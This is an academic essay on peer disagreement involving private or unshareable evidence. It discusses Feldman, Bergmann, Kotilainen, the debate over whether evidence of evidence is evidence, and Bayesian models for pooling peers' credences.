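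Even if such a theory is right, van Inwagen could use it only after deciding whether he has an insight or an illusion. He can have the insight only if *p* entails *q*, and in the story Lewis looked for that entailment and could not see it.

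## When both sides have private evidence

In van Inwagen's story only one of the two men has an insight, but Lewis might have had one too. King describes two philosophers who match their evidence about free will, and in a variation on the example he gives them opposite intuitions. It seems to Peter that freedom requires indeterminism, and to David that it doesn't. If intuitions are evidence, each man has some evidence that the other lacks.

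In a course on religion that Feldman co-taught, students disagreed about whether God exists, and many were happy to say that reasonable people can disagree. Feldman argues that neither the theists nor the atheists were entitled to their belief, even if each group had private evidence that justified it. He thus rejects the idea that both sides may keep their beliefs because each is responding properly to the evidence it has.

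### Feldman's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each party has private evidence for his or her own view.
2. Each knows that the other has private evidence too.
3. Neither has any reason to think that the other's private evidence is worse.
4. So neither may favour his or her own.

The conclusion follows only if evidence doesn't count for more just because it is one's own. Feldman thinks it plainly doesn't. Someone who disagreed would have to tell her opponent that their insights conflict but that she will believe P anyway because her own insight supports it. Feldman also holds that evidence of evidence is evidence, so Peter has to take David's intuition into account even though he doesn't share it. This makes it especially hard to say, as the students did, that both sides are reasonable, because if Peter admits that David has good evidence, he admits that there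 is good evidence against his own belief.

Feldman supports the argument with an example about eyesight. Two people stand at a window overlooking a college quad. Each knows that the other is honest and sees about as well as he does. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, which would not be unusual. The other seems to see nobody there. Before they speak, both have reasonable beliefs. Once they tell each other what they see, Feldman thinks, both should suspend judgement. Either one is seeing things or the other is missing something, and neither has any reason to think that the other is the one who is wrong. The first can describe what he sees, but the description won't make his friend see it too.

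In a second example, Feldman returns to Lefty and Righty, only one of whom can be guilty, but gives one detective the evidence against Lefty and another the evidence against Righty. Each reasonably believes that her own suspect did it. Then each learns about the other's evidence, which is equally good. Feldman remarks that the principles of rational belief do not include "a law of inertia". If the first detective went on believing that Lefty was guilty, she would be favouring one body of evidence only because she found it first.

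In the window case, somebody's eyes or brain must have malfunctioned, but the detectives may both have done their work well, like Christensen's two pollsters. The detectives are also better off than Peter and David in one respect, because they can exchange files and work out which case is stronger. People with opposite intuitions have to judge the strength of evidence they will never have.

In *Peerage*, Earl Conee makes a similar point about experts in a scholarly controversy. An expert who has worked on one side for years may know many details of the case for it that she has never managed to pass on, and she may think they tip the balance. But the experts on the other side have unshared details of their own, which she can't weigh against hers because she doesn't know what they are.

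Treating both sides alike doesn't always mean suspending judgement, however. Feldman doesn't discuss how often people make each kind of visual mistake, and they overlook things far more often than they see people who aren't there. Suppose that someone with good eyesight overlooks a person in the middle of the quad one time in 100, and seems to see a person who isn't there one time in 10,000. If the dean is on the quad a fifth of the time and the two observers' errors are independent, their disagreement makes it about 96 percent likely that he is there. Both observers should then believe that he is, including the one who sees nobody. The man who sees the dean can keep his belief, but only because of a fact about human eyesight that his friend can know just as well. Feldman's verdict is right if neither of them has any idea which mistake is more common.

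### Equally good, or only not known to be worse

Premise 2 is true of Peter and David, who have told each other about their intuitions. It is less certain when people can't describe their evidence in much detail. Bergmann (2024), in *Can Christians Plausibly Explain Virtuous Non-Christians?*, warns that it is hard to know exactly what another person's evidence is. He thinks that even former Christians can't be sure they once had the kind of evidence other Christians have. So a person may know that her opponent has *some* private evidence without knowing how good it is.

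This matters for premise 3, because having no reason to think the other side's evidence is worse is different from having reason to think it is equally good. People in Feldman's examples do have reason to think it is equally good, since the observers know that their eyesight is comparable and the detectives know the same about their files. People who disagree about philosophy or politics seldom know that their evidence is comparable.

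King doubts that people often have the same evidence, and adds that they rarely have good reason to think they are equally good at responding to it. If so, they can rarely be confident that they are peers. In one example, Smith trusts the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, while Jones trusts the *New York Times*. Even if they both read both papers so that they had the same information, Jones would end up with more true beliefs if the *Times* is more reliable. Private evidence adds to the difficulty, because if intuitions count as evidence, Peter and David have good reason to *deny* that their evidence is the same.

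King argues that it isn't enough for peers to be roughly equal, because a small difference in evidence can make a large difference to what people should believe. Two detectives, Holmes and Mason, might share all the evidence in a murder case except one piece, which only Holmes has and which proves the defendant guilty. Holmes may go on believing that the defendant is guilty when Mason disagrees. A private insight might conceivably be just as decisive, but neither Peter nor David can tell whether he is in Holmes's position or Mason's.

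Not knowing which of two people is better placed isn't the same as knowing that they are equal. *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* compares it to being unable to tell which of two people is older, even though they are almost certainly not exactly the same age. The difference may not matter for deciding what to believe now. Suppose two birdwatchers disagree about whether a distant bird is a pheasant. One is right about such things 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, but neither knows which is which. If their errors are independent, the better birdwatcher has about an 86 percent chance of being right when they disagree. But each is equally likely to be the better one, so each should be only 50 percent confident of being right, just as if they knew they were equals.

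The birdwatchers have a good reason to check their records, because one of them could then become much more confident and the other should switch sides. People who already know they are equals lack this reason, since they would learn nothing from the check. When philosophical intuitions conflict, there may be no records to check, so the ignorance could last indefinitely.

The situation is different when a person knows how strong her own evidence is but not how strong the other side's is. Suppose the first detective's file has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of Lefty's guilt. If she began with a credence of 0.5, she is now about 95 percent confident. She then hears that a colleague has a file against Righty. It could be as strong as hers, or it could have a likelihood ratio of only 2, and she knows that if Righty were guilty, strong and weak files against him would be equally common. If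 the two files are independent, she should drop to about 85 percent. She doesn't have to suspend judgement, because the other file can't be stronger than hers and may well be weaker.

Someone with an insight is rarely in this position. A detective can look up how often the laboratory makes mistakes, but Peter has no similar way to check his intuition. He doesn't know how strong either intuition is, so he is in much the same position as the birdwatchers.

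King thinks that critics of steadfastness should stop relying on peerhood and appeal to this kind of ignorance instead. He offers them the principle that if you know someone disagrees with you, and you have no reason to think you are better placed to be right, it isn't rational to keep your belief. The principle applies even to a person who has better evidence and has assessed it correctly, as long as she has no reason to think so. King finds this plausible, but he leaves open how often people lack such reasons and whether the reasons must be independent of the dispute. If the principle is right, premise 3 should be read as a burden on the believer, and Feldman doesn't need to prove that private insights are equally good.

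### Demoting the other side's insight

Bergmann thinks that people with private evidence can often meet this burden. He accepts that a person comes under pressure to give up a controversial belief if those who reject it are as intelligent and sincere as she is, have roughly the same evidence, and are roughly as competent at responding to it. But she can grant that her opponents are as intelligent and sincere as she is while denying that their evidence is as good. *Religious Disagreement and Rational Demotion* (2015) describes two main outcomes of discovering a disagreement. Either it defeats one's own belief or one demotes the person who disagrees. Here the demotion is modest because it concerns only the opponent's evidence.

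Much of this evidence consists of seemings, which are experiences of a proposition striking one as true before one decides to believe it. In Bergmann's main example, a Christian has various seemings about God, and it also seems to her that the beliefs she bases on them are rational. She has no comparable evidence for seemings that conflict with Christian teaching, and she has some evidence that they are misleading. She may therefore regard the other side's insight as merely apparent. Bergmann suspects that atheists, agnostics and Muslims can use a similar strategy. If he is right, two opponents could each rationally dismiss the other's insight.

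He compares the Christian to an expertly framed defendant. All the public evidence points to the defendant's guilt, and he has no alibi, but he clearly remembers being alone somewhere else at the time of the crime. The defendant can think that the jurors are intelligent and are drawing a sensible conclusion from what they have heard, and still be sure that they are wrong.

The defendant is surely entitled to his belief. But the jurors have no memories of the afternoon that conflict with his, so his private evidence is one-sided, like that of the neighbour accused of scratching a car. To make the case two-sided, suppose a close friend clearly remembers spending that whole afternoon with him near the scene of the crime. Both men have good memories, and neither has any reason to lie. The defendant can no longer settle the matter by consulting his own memory, because his friend's memory is the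 same kind of evidence. He needs a further reason to think his friend is the one who has got the day wrong.

Feldman had answered views of this kind some years earlier, arguing that a belief about which of two people is suffering from a cognitive illusion needs evidence like any other belief. If the theists have reasons to think they are the better judges, they can share them. If those reasons are good, everyone should agree about who the better judges are and accept their verdict; otherwise, nobody has grounds for preferring one view to the other.

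This answer doesn't account for the possibility that the Christian's grounds for demoting her opponents are themselves private. She can report that her beliefs seem rational to her, but her report doesn't make them seem rational to anybody else. However, Feldman's original argument also applies to these further seemings. Suppose the man who seems to see the dean has a strong feeling that his own eyes are reliable and his friend's aren't, while the friend has a strong feeling that the reverse is true. They would be no closer to knowing whether the dean was there.

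Feldman discusses a similar move by two detectives who share all their evidence. Lefty has embezzled money from the firm, and Righty is suspected of having an affair. One detective gives more weight to the embezzlement and the other to the affair. Feldman thinks they need reasons for these weightings and can't have the weightings "for free". Bergmann might reply that everyone has to stop giving reasons somewhere and rely on how things seem. That is probably true, but it applies equally to both detectives, so it favours neither.

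The policy of demotion also cannot work well for everyone who follows it. When one person believes a claim and another denies it, exactly one of them is right. If both dismiss the other's insight and remain 90 percent confident, then over many such disputes people will be right only half the time. Some people may have better evidence and deserve their confidence, but each person needs a reason to think she is one of them. Vahid (2014), in *Some Problems With Steadfast Strategies for Rational Disagreement*, allows, as van Inwagen did, that people who are equals in general can differ in reliability on one topic, but this possibility gives neither of them a reason to think her own insight is better.

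Bergmann's position is more attractive when the other side's view is appalling. According to Theo-Puzzles' *Are There Empirically Informed Solutions to the Problem of Religious Disagreement?* (2021), Bergmann has argued from cases like Sally's. Sally believes that it is wrong to torture and murder babies for fun, and discovers that Jane, whom she regards as her peer on moral questions, disagrees. The argument is that Sally's moral intuition is so strong that it should outweigh any worry about the disagreement, and that if she may stand firm here, people may sometimes stand firm elsewhere too.

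Feldman doesn't think people should give up such beliefs either. The philosopher Gideon Rosen claims that if cruelty still strikes him as self-evidently wrong after he has met someone who prizes it, he has a powerful ground for his conviction. Feldman agrees that the person who prizes cruelty is missing something, but he expects that discussing that person's other beliefs in detail would reveal enough oddities to make the whole outlook suspect. Similarly, Sally has reasons to doubt Jane besides her own intuition, one being that almost everyone else shares it. People who disagree about free will or the existence of God usually have no such advantage, so drawing conclusions about them from Sally's case is risky.

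### Having to defend a belief to others

*Begging the Question Against a Peer?* (Kotilainen 2021) examines another way to rule out private evidence as a symmetry-breaker, based on a dialectical conception of justification taken mainly from the philosopher Markus Lammenranta. On this conception, a person is justified in believing something only if she can defend it against appropriate challenges with arguments that don't assume the disputed point. Which challenges are appropriate depends on the setting. In everyday life people may ignore most sceptical doubts, but a philosopher writing about scepticism may not.

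On this conception, evidence that is hidden even from its owner can't break the symmetry. Kotilainen borrows an example from Sosa, who asks why a person believes that her school maths teacher was named Mrs Hanson. Most people would find it surprisingly hard to produce their evidence for such a belief, and they can't answer a challenge with evidence they can't find. People can at least report how they feel, and Kotilainen allows that such reports occasionally settle a dispute. A woman who tells a colleague that she slept badly might have to concede that he is thinking more clearly than she is. But Peter won't persuade David by reporting an intuition that David doesn't share, and if he keeps repeating the report, he is just assuming that his own side is right.

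The dialectical conception suits some subjects better than others. Kotilainen imagines someone who insists that he has good reasons for his opinion about global taxation but forgets them whenever there is a debate. Few people would regard his opinion as justified. By contrast, someone can know that she isn't in pain without having to defend this to anybody. Kotilainen therefore suggests that political, philosophical and scientific beliefs typically need a public defence, while some more private beliefs don't.

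Bergmann's defendant doesn't fit neatly into either group. His whereabouts at the time of the crime are a public question, which a court is debating, but like the accused neighbour, he seems justified in believing an answer that he can't successfully defend. Perhaps memories of one's own recent past belong in the same group as pains, but then we need a reason to think that philosophical insights don't belong there too.

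An alternative to the dialectical conception is what Kotilainen calls an individualistic one, on which a person's justification depends only on things like her own experiences, beliefs and mental abilities. Private evidence can then help justify her beliefs whether or not she can defend them. Kotilainen infers that conciliationists who hold an individualistic conception can't consistently treat all appeals to private evidence as weak. This seems right, but Feldman doesn't treat them as weak. He grants that the insights on both sides have force, and asks what each person should believe after learning about the other's. What Peter knows about David's intuition is part of Peter's own evidence, so it can weaken his justification even on an individualistic conception. The choice between the two conceptions matters more when only one side has private evidence, as in the defendant's case.

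Kotilainen also denies that the dialectical conception would force people to conciliate whenever they disagree, which puts him at odds with more sceptical philosophers such as Lammenranta and Diego Machuca. Peers usually have arguments they could share but haven't yet. For example, philosophers and neuroscientists are still exchanging evidence about how the mind relates to the brain. A person in such a debate may be able to defend her belief with arguments her opponent hasn't heard or fully taken in. This helps people whose evidence is merely unshared, but not van Inwagen, who thought Lewis had already understood all his arguments.

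### Suspending judgement or losing some confidence

Feldman usually writes as if belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement were the only possible attitudes, so he recommends suspension when two bodies of evidence cancel out. If we use credences instead, the right credence depends on what evidence remains after the two bodies cancel out.

Suppose that each detective's file has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of her own suspect's guilt. Both detectives also know about a witness whose testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of Lefty's guilt. If they began with a credence of 0.5 and the three pieces of evidence are independent, the first detective is about 97 percent confident that Lefty did it, and the second is about 69 percent confident that Righty did. When they learn about each other's files, the files cancel out, leaving only the testimony. Both detectives should then be 80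 percent confident that Lefty is guilty, rather than suspend judgement.

Peter and David can't fall back on their shared arguments so easily, because they disagree about what those arguments support. Feldman notices the same problem in the dispute about God. The theist believes that God exists and that the shared evidence supports this, while the atheist denies both. It is hard to see how either could be justified in their view of the first claim while suspending judgement about the second. If their private evidence consists of opposite impressions of how strong the shared arguments are, cancelling those impressions leaves them with no agreed evidence to rely on. In such a case, a credence near the middle is more plausible, and Feldman's recommendation is about right.

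When people know only that the other side has some private evidence, a smaller change may be enough. King points out that a view can require people to become less confident without requiring them to give up their beliefs. The detective who dropped from 95 to 85 percent still thinks Lefty is probably guilty. In *Evidentialism, Higher-Order Evidence, and Disagreement* (2009), Feldman denies that there is any true general principle about how to respond to disagreement, except that people should follow their evidence. So it would be a mistake to turn his argument into a rule that people must suspend judgement whenever both sides have private evidence.

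People can suspend judgement and still act. Feldman describes two travellers on their way to an important meeting who reach a fork that isn't on their map. One goes left and the other right. Both choices are reasonable, although neither traveller could reasonably believe he had picked the correct road. Feldman also thinks that people can reasonably keep arguing for the views that seem right to them, because doing so may make the search for truth more successful.

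## What a report of unshareable evidence tells the listener

When Peter tells David that freedom seems to him to require indeterminism, David learns that a competent philosopher has that intuition, though he doesn't come to have it himself. So a person who says "I have evidence that I can't give you" has already shared part of her evidence.

People rely on such reports all the time. In *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, Eder and Brössel mention someone whose partner looks in the fridge and reports that there is no milk. In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, Tal and Comesaña use a news item saying that researchers have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent phone use. Readers should become more confident of the link even if they don't know what the evidence is. The same would be true if researchers announced that they had excellent evidence for something and then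 died before telling anyone what it was.

### Evidence of evidence

Feldman's slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" is meant to cover reports of unshareable evidence. His more careful version is that evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim.

*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2011) shows that the principle is false on a simple reading, where evidence for a claim is anything that raises its probability. Suppose someone draws a card at random from a standard pack and John sees which card it is. We learn only that it is black. This raises the probability that John has seen the ace of spades from 1/52 to 1/26, and seeing that card would give him conclusive evidence that it is an ace. But the probability that the card is an ace stays at 1/13, since it was 4/52 and is now 2/26. We therefore have evidence that John has a particular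 piece of evidence for an ace, but no reason to become more confident that the card is an ace.

John hasn't said anything in this example. If he told us that he had conclusive evidence that the card was an ace, we should believe him. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that he has seen the ace of spades but, as Tal and Comesaña point out, no more likely that he has seen some ace or other. Someone with unshareable evidence can usually report only that she has *some* evidence for her view. Tal and Comesaña therefore think that the principle that matters for disagreement is one about unspecified evidence.

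That principle has exceptions too. Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* changes the example so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black then doubles the probability that John has evidence of an ace, but the probability of an ace is still 1/13.

Feldman later retreated to a weaker version, on which anyone with evidence that somebody has evidence for a claim has at least some evidence for it herself. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, reply that this is true but uninteresting. If we know the card is black, we also know it isn't the jack of hearts, and that fact on its own raises the probability of an ace from 4/52 to 4/51. Almost any information entails something that would, on its own, support almost any claim. A listener wants to know whether she should be more confident after taking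 everything into account, which Feldman's later version doesn't settle.

Tal and Comesaña propose a different repair. Their principle covers the evidence there is, whether or not anyone has it, and makes an exception for information that defeats that evidence. The exception handles statements like "There is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it didn't." Moretti, in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, objects that the repaired principle would still make Aristotle's snoring evidence that there is a mouse in the house. The snoring supports the claim that Aristotle snored *and* there is a mouse in the house, which entails that there is a mouse in the house. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks that this objection and one from Roche both fail, but offers a different objection to the principle.

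Roche's own version holds without exception. Let $R$ be the speaker's report, $G$ the proposition that she has good evidence, and $p$ the disputed claim. Suppose that $R$ makes $G$ more likely and $G$ makes $p$ more likely. Then $R$ makes $p$ more likely as long as

$$P(p\mid G,R)\ge P(p\mid G)\quad\text{and}\quad P(p\mid \neg G,R)\ge P(p\mid \neg G).$$

The condition is that the report mustn't count against $p$, whether we assume that the speaker has good evidence or that she doesn't. The proof is that the probability of $p$ is a weighted average of its probability given $G$ and its probability given not-$G$. The report shifts weight towards the higher of the two and, if the condition holds, lowers neither. The card examples violate the condition. If John hasn't seen the ace of spades, the probability of an ace is 3/51, or about 6 percent. Learning that the card is black lowers it to 1/25,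 or 4 percent, because that rules out the two red aces.

Roche argues that ordinary disagreements satisfy the condition. Suppose an email yesterday scheduled a departmental meeting for 4:30 tomorrow, but a trusted colleague is confident that it is at 3:30 today. If he has good evidence, his confidence doesn't count against his claim. Even if his evidence isn't quite good enough, it probably comes close, so his confidence slightly supports the claim. So you should become more confident that the meeting is today.

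Roche's *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, a reply that shares its main title with Tal and Comesaña's paper, describes a possible exception involving a more peculiar colleague. You are already 85 percent confident that the meeting is at 3:30 today when you learn that he is confident of it too. He has good evidence for two thirds of the propositions he has considered, and for 90 percent of those he is confident about. His confidence therefore makes it more likely that he has good evidence. But only 81 percent of the things he is confident about are true, so you should lower your credence to 81 percent. Your credence should fall because he is always wrong when he is confident without good evidence, although three quarters of all the propositions for which he lacks good evidence are true.

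Few people are like this about meetings, but someone with a taste for startling conclusions might be like this about philosophy. Her genuine insights could be excellent and her illusions nearly always false. If David has no reason to think Peter is like that, Roche's condition holds, and Peter's report is some evidence against compatibilism, though the principle doesn't determine how much.

### What the listener doesn't get

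Late could have told Early, "I've heard something that makes me expect a dry day." Early would then have known that Late had evidence for a dry day and roughly how strong Late thought it was. But Early couldn't have checked whether the forecast was for the right town or whether it was newer than the six o'clock one.

It is also hard to combine evidence with one's own without knowing what it is. If $A$ is the listener's evidence and $B$ is the speaker's, the value of $B$ to the listener depends on the likelihood ratio

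$$\frac{P(B\mid A,p)}{P(B\mid A,\neg p)}.$$

This can be very different from the ratio for $B$ alone. Eder and Brössel give the example of Melina, a detective whose evidence points to Lefty. She learns that her colleague Vincent, working with the chief of police, has found evidence against Righty. But she knows that the chief is having a secret affair with Lefty, so she would expect such evidence to turn up even if Lefty were guilty, and she doesn't change her mind. By contrast, suppose two lazy referees each read a different half of a report on a research project, and both conclude that the project is going well. Both should become more confident when they learn of each other's conclusions. Melina can discount Vincent's evidence because she knows something about where it came from, whereas David may have no idea where Peter's intuition came from.

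Eder and Brössel also consider a speaker who has all of the listener's evidence and more. If all of the speaker's evidence is true, and the two people would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, the listener should adopt the speaker's credence. So if Lewis had agreed that van Inwagen had all of Lewis's evidence plus an incommunicable insight, and that they reasoned alike, Lewis should have become an incompatibilist. To remain a compatibilist, he would have had to reject part of this account, perhaps by regarding the insight as an illusion or by claiming one of his own. Van Inwagen therefore can't expect a reasonable opponent to accept his whole account of their disagreement and still disagree.

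Listeners may also doubt the speaker's reasoning. Patients often know more than their physicians about where it hurts and how an injury happened, but physicians seldom accept a patient's diagnosis. They ask for the details and interpret them for themselves. A listener can't do this with an insight the speaker is unable to communicate, so she has to decide how far to trust the report itself.

### Discounting the report

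The relevant likelihood ratio for the listener is that of the report, which may be lower than that of the experience itself because people can report an insight they haven't had.

Suppose again that someone has an apparent insight into 60 percent of the true claims she considers and 20 percent of the false ones. She always reports it when she does. When she doesn't have one, she claims one anyway with probability $c$, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio of her report is then

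$$\frac{0.6+0.4c}{0.2+0.8c}.$$

If $c$ is 0, the ratio is 3, as before, and the listener should move from a credence of 0.5 to 0.75. If $c$ is 0.25, the ratio falls to 1.75 and the listener should move only to about 0.64. If $c$ is 1, the listener should stay at 0.5. If the speaker really has had the experience and knows it, her own credence should be 0.75 whatever $c$ is. The possibility that she is bluffing therefore gives only the listener a reason for caution. The difference will be small between old friends who trust each other.

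People can wrongly claim an insight without lying. They exaggerate a vague hunch in the heat of an argument, or mistake stubbornness for insight. Someone who knows that she does this should be less sure that she has had an insight.

Miscalibration is a separate problem, because a person can have the experience, report it honestly and still overrate it as evidence. If 70 percent of the claims she calls 95 percent certain turn out to be true, a listener with no other evidence should be 70 percent confident in such a claim. If she knows her record, she also has reason to correct for it.

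For insights into free will, a listener has no record like the caddy's from which to estimate bluffing and miscalibration. A speaker who wants to win the argument can claim such an insight with little risk, since no one can show that she was wrong. Listeners should therefore expect more false claims of insight on subjects like this, though they can only guess how many more.

Listeners may still have indirect clues about how seriously to take a claim of special insight. A philosopher who admits that she has no special insight into most of the views she defends deserves more attention when she does claim such insight. If she claims it in every dispute, her listeners learn no more from the claim than from her opinion alone. Similarly, if David already took Peter's incompatibilism into account as the opinion of a peer, he should be careful not to count it again when Peter mentions the intuition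 behind it.

### Does a judgement replace the evidence behind it?

Peter himself could also count the same evidence twice. He has his intuition, and he knows that a competent philosopher, himself, has judged that freedom requires indeterminism. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, asks how much evidence a person in this position has. The intuition and the judgement might both count, or either one might make the other redundant.

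One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, the second makes no further difference. Fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest the suspect was there. Once detectives know the suspect was there during the crime, the fingerprints no longer help them.

If judgements screen off evidence in this way, Peter is in the same position as an onlooker who has heard both men's opinions. He has one competent verdict for incompatibilism and one against, and his intuition adds nothing. His private evidence could not break the symmetry, and David would lose nothing important by not having it. Weatherson thinks the equal weight view depends on judgements screening off evidence. If they don't, the two verdicts may cancel out, but Peter still has the evidence on which he based his. In Weatherson's examples both people have the same evidence, so the remaining evidence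 favours the one who judged it correctly. When the evidence is private, David may also have evidence of his own remaining.

If the evidence screens off the judgement instead, Peter gains nothing by noticing that he has formed an opinion, but David, who lacks the evidence, can still learn from Peter's opinion. This seems the most natural view of ordinary cases. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?*, notes that many epistemologists think a friend's confidence can be evidence for what the friend believes. The title raises the question of whether one's own confidence can be evidence too. If it always counted as extra evidence, Peter could become more confident just by noticing that he was confident.

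Weatherson argues that judgements don't screen off evidence, because otherwise people would end up with no evidence at all. If Peter's judgement replaced his intuition, he would have to make a new judgement on the basis of the old one. The new judgement would replace the old one, and so on. Someone might reply that the process is harmless because a rational person would reach the same judgement at every step. Weatherson answers with a slightly overconfident judge of baseball games. When the judge's credence is $x$, the rational credence for someone who knows only this is

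$$y=x+\frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{50}.$$

If the judge is 75 percent confident that the home team will win, a listener with no other information should be 73 percent confident and can stop there. But if the judge had to treat each corrected judgement as his only evidence and correct it in the same way, his confidence would fall from 73 to about 71 percent and keep falling towards 50. That would be absurd if he knew that the home team was much stronger and that stronger teams usually win.

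Weatherson also answers cases like Christensen's drugged doctor. Perhaps she should have the dose checked because doctors have a special duty to be careful, not because she should doubt her calculation. In his own example, Helen is twelve hours into a shift, when doctors are typically too cautious. She thinks a drug is probably right for her patient, but the symptoms leave a real chance that it would be harmful, which further tests could rule out. If her judgement replaced the medical evidence, she should apparently correct for excessive caution and prescribe the drug at once. Weatherson thinks this would be terrible medical practice.

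These arguments make it hard to believe that evidence disappears once someone has formed a judgement, but the evidence may still lose some of its force. The drugged doctor should also refuse to bet heavily on her answer when no patient is at risk, which suggests that she really should be less confident. Weatherson himself allows that it may be reasonable to be more tentative after a disagreement.

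How much the listener misses depends on the speaker's evidence. If Peter's only evidence is that incompatibilism strikes him as true, he reports most of it by saying so. The historian who has read about a war for thirty years has much more evidence for her verdict, but she can't remember all of it. If she could remember all the letters she read, her colleague might notice that half of them came from the same boastful general. The listener misses the most when the speaker has a genuine insight into why something must be true. He learns only that she seems to see why, and she would have told him the same thing if she had been under an illusion.

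## Probability models of peers with private signals

A listener can't have the speaker's private evidence, but she may work out how strong it is from how far it changed the speaker's mind. The simplest models of this have two people, each with one piece of evidence that the other never sees, which economists call a private signal.

### Two experts and a painting

Suppose 10 percent of the paintings that reach an auction house under a certain artist's name are genuine. Two experts, Alice and Ben, know this figure, so each starts with a credence of 10 percent that the latest arrival is genuine. This is their common prior. Alice then studies the brushwork, and Ben studies how the hands are drawn. Neither can explain what they see, but Alice ends up 50 percent confident that the painting is genuine and Ben only 2 percent. They then tell each other these figures.

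If they averaged their probabilities, both would move to 26 percent. Counting paintings gives a different answer. Suppose there are 10,000 paintings like this one, 1,000 genuine and 9,000 fake. If Alice gets her favourable impression from 90 percent of the genuine ones and 10 percent of the fakes, she gets it from 900 of each, so it leaves her at 50 percent. If Ben gets his unfavourable impression from 18 percent of the genuine ones and 98 percent of the fakes, he gets it from 180 genuine paintings and 8,820 fakes, so it leaves him at 2 percent.

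Of the 1,800 paintings that give Alice her impression, 900 are genuine and 900 are fakes. Ben gets his impression from 18 percent of the genuine ones (162) and 98 percent of the fakes (882). So 1,044 paintings give both impressions, and 162 of them are genuine. Both experts should move to about 16 percent confidence that the painting is genuine.

This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent given the truth. Among genuine paintings, the ones that impress Alice must be just as likely as the others to displease Ben, and the same must hold among fakes. Over many paintings, Alice and Ben would still tend to agree, because both can tell genuine paintings from fakes better than chance.

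A short formula gives the same answer. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1/9, 50 percent to odds of 1, and 2 percent to odds of 1/49. A signal multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio. If $O_0$ stands for the prior odds and $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the two likelihood ratios, Alice's odds are $O_A = O_0L_A$ and Ben's are $O_B = O_0L_B$. Someone who had both signals would multiply the prior odds by both ratios:

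$$O = O_0 L_A L_B = \frac{O_A\,O_B}{O_0}.$$

The combined odds are therefore one expert's odds times the other's, divided by the prior odds. Dividing keeps the prior from counting twice, since both experts' odds already include it. For the painting, the formula gives odds of $1 \times \tfrac{1}{49} \div \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{9}{49}$, which is again a probability of about 16 percent.

Swapping Alice and Ben in this formula doesn't change the result, so neither expert's own signal gets extra weight. Each expert multiplies their odds by the strength of the other's signal. Ben's odds rise by a factor of 9 and Alice's fall by a factor of about 5.4. Alice's odds change less because her signal is stronger, which Ben can see as well as she can. Equally strong signals would have cancelled out, as in Feldman's examples, and both experts would have returned to 10 percent.

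Someone may stand firm if only she has a private signal. If Ben had not seen the painting, he would still be at 10 percent, and the formula would leave Alice at 50 percent. But this requires that Ben have no signal at all. If he had examined the brushwork and noticed nothing special, that would be some evidence, as it is when Conee's philosopher has no impression that a conclusion is true but his peer seems to see that it is.

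After the exchange, Alice and Ben agree, which fits economist Robert Aumann's theorem that people with a common prior can't disagree once their credences are common knowledge.

### Combining evidence that nobody describes

In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2010) derives the same rule for groups of any size. He is interested in evidence that is too complex or personal to describe, or that other people might not have a concept for. For example, one juror may notice a suspicious smile on a defendant's face, while the others wouldn't recognize one. She only has to report how confident she was before and after seeing it for the rest of the jury to take full account of it.

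This result is important for the debate about private evidence. When Dietrich's assumptions hold, a peer who can't examine my evidence can still give it exactly the weight that I do, so I don't have to weigh it for both of us. The privacy of the evidence is then no reason for us to end up with different credences.

The prior matters even when people agree. Dietrich considers a group whose members are all 70 percent confident in a claim. If they all started at 50 percent, each has found separate evidence for the claim, and together they should be more than 70 percent confident. If they started above 70 percent, each has found evidence against it, and together they should be less than 70 percent confident. By his formula, two people who are both at 75 percent should rise to about 99 percent if their prior was 10 percent, but fall to 50 percent if it was 90 percent.

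Dietrich assumes that the group adopts each member's own judgement of how likely her evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. He argues that the others never observed the evidence and so cannot judge it. This assumption is sensible for jurors who trust each other, but it is harder to accept in a dispute. If Peter overrates his intuitions about free will, a group that followed this policy would overrate them too.

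### Upco and synergy

People often hear someone's credence without learning her prior. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a simpler rule for such cases, which they call upco. It consists in multiplying the two people's odds. If their credences are $x$ and $y$, both should move to

$$\frac{xy}{xy+(1-x)(1-y)}.$$

This matches the rule for Alice and Ben when the prior is 50 percent, since the prior odds are then 1 and dividing by them changes nothing. Easwaran and colleagues offer upco only as a shortcut. Ideally, a person would treat a peer's credence like any other evidence, but she would first need a view on how likely the peer was to report each possible figure. They calculate that preparing this way for just two peers, each reporting on two propositions in steps of 0.1, would require credences over more than 300,000 possibilities.

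Upco often takes people outside the range of the credences they started with. Suppose two friends can't remember whether Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay or Paraguay, and each is 60 percent confident that it is Uruguay. Their odds are 3/2 each, so upco gives odds of 9/4, or about 69 percent. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. In another case, which they take from Christensen, a doctor is 97 percent confident in a dose and an equally good colleague independently arrives at 96 percent. Upco takes both above 99.8 percent, because both doctors are very unlikely to have made a bad mistake.

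Averaging never produces synergy, and its result depends on the order of the conversations. In another of their examples, someone at 30 percent who averages first with a peer at 50 percent and then with a peer at 80 percent ends at 60 percent, but she ends at 52.5 percent if she meets them in the opposite order. With upco, she ends at about 63 percent in either order.

Elkin and Wheeler reject synergy in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, defending the principle that a resolution should not fall outside the range of views the peers have expressed. This is plausible when the peers' opinions come from the same information and add nothing to each other, but much less so when the peers have private signals. For example, if two witnesses who have never met both give a suspect an alibi, a detective should be more confident in it than either witness, because each provides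 separate evidence.

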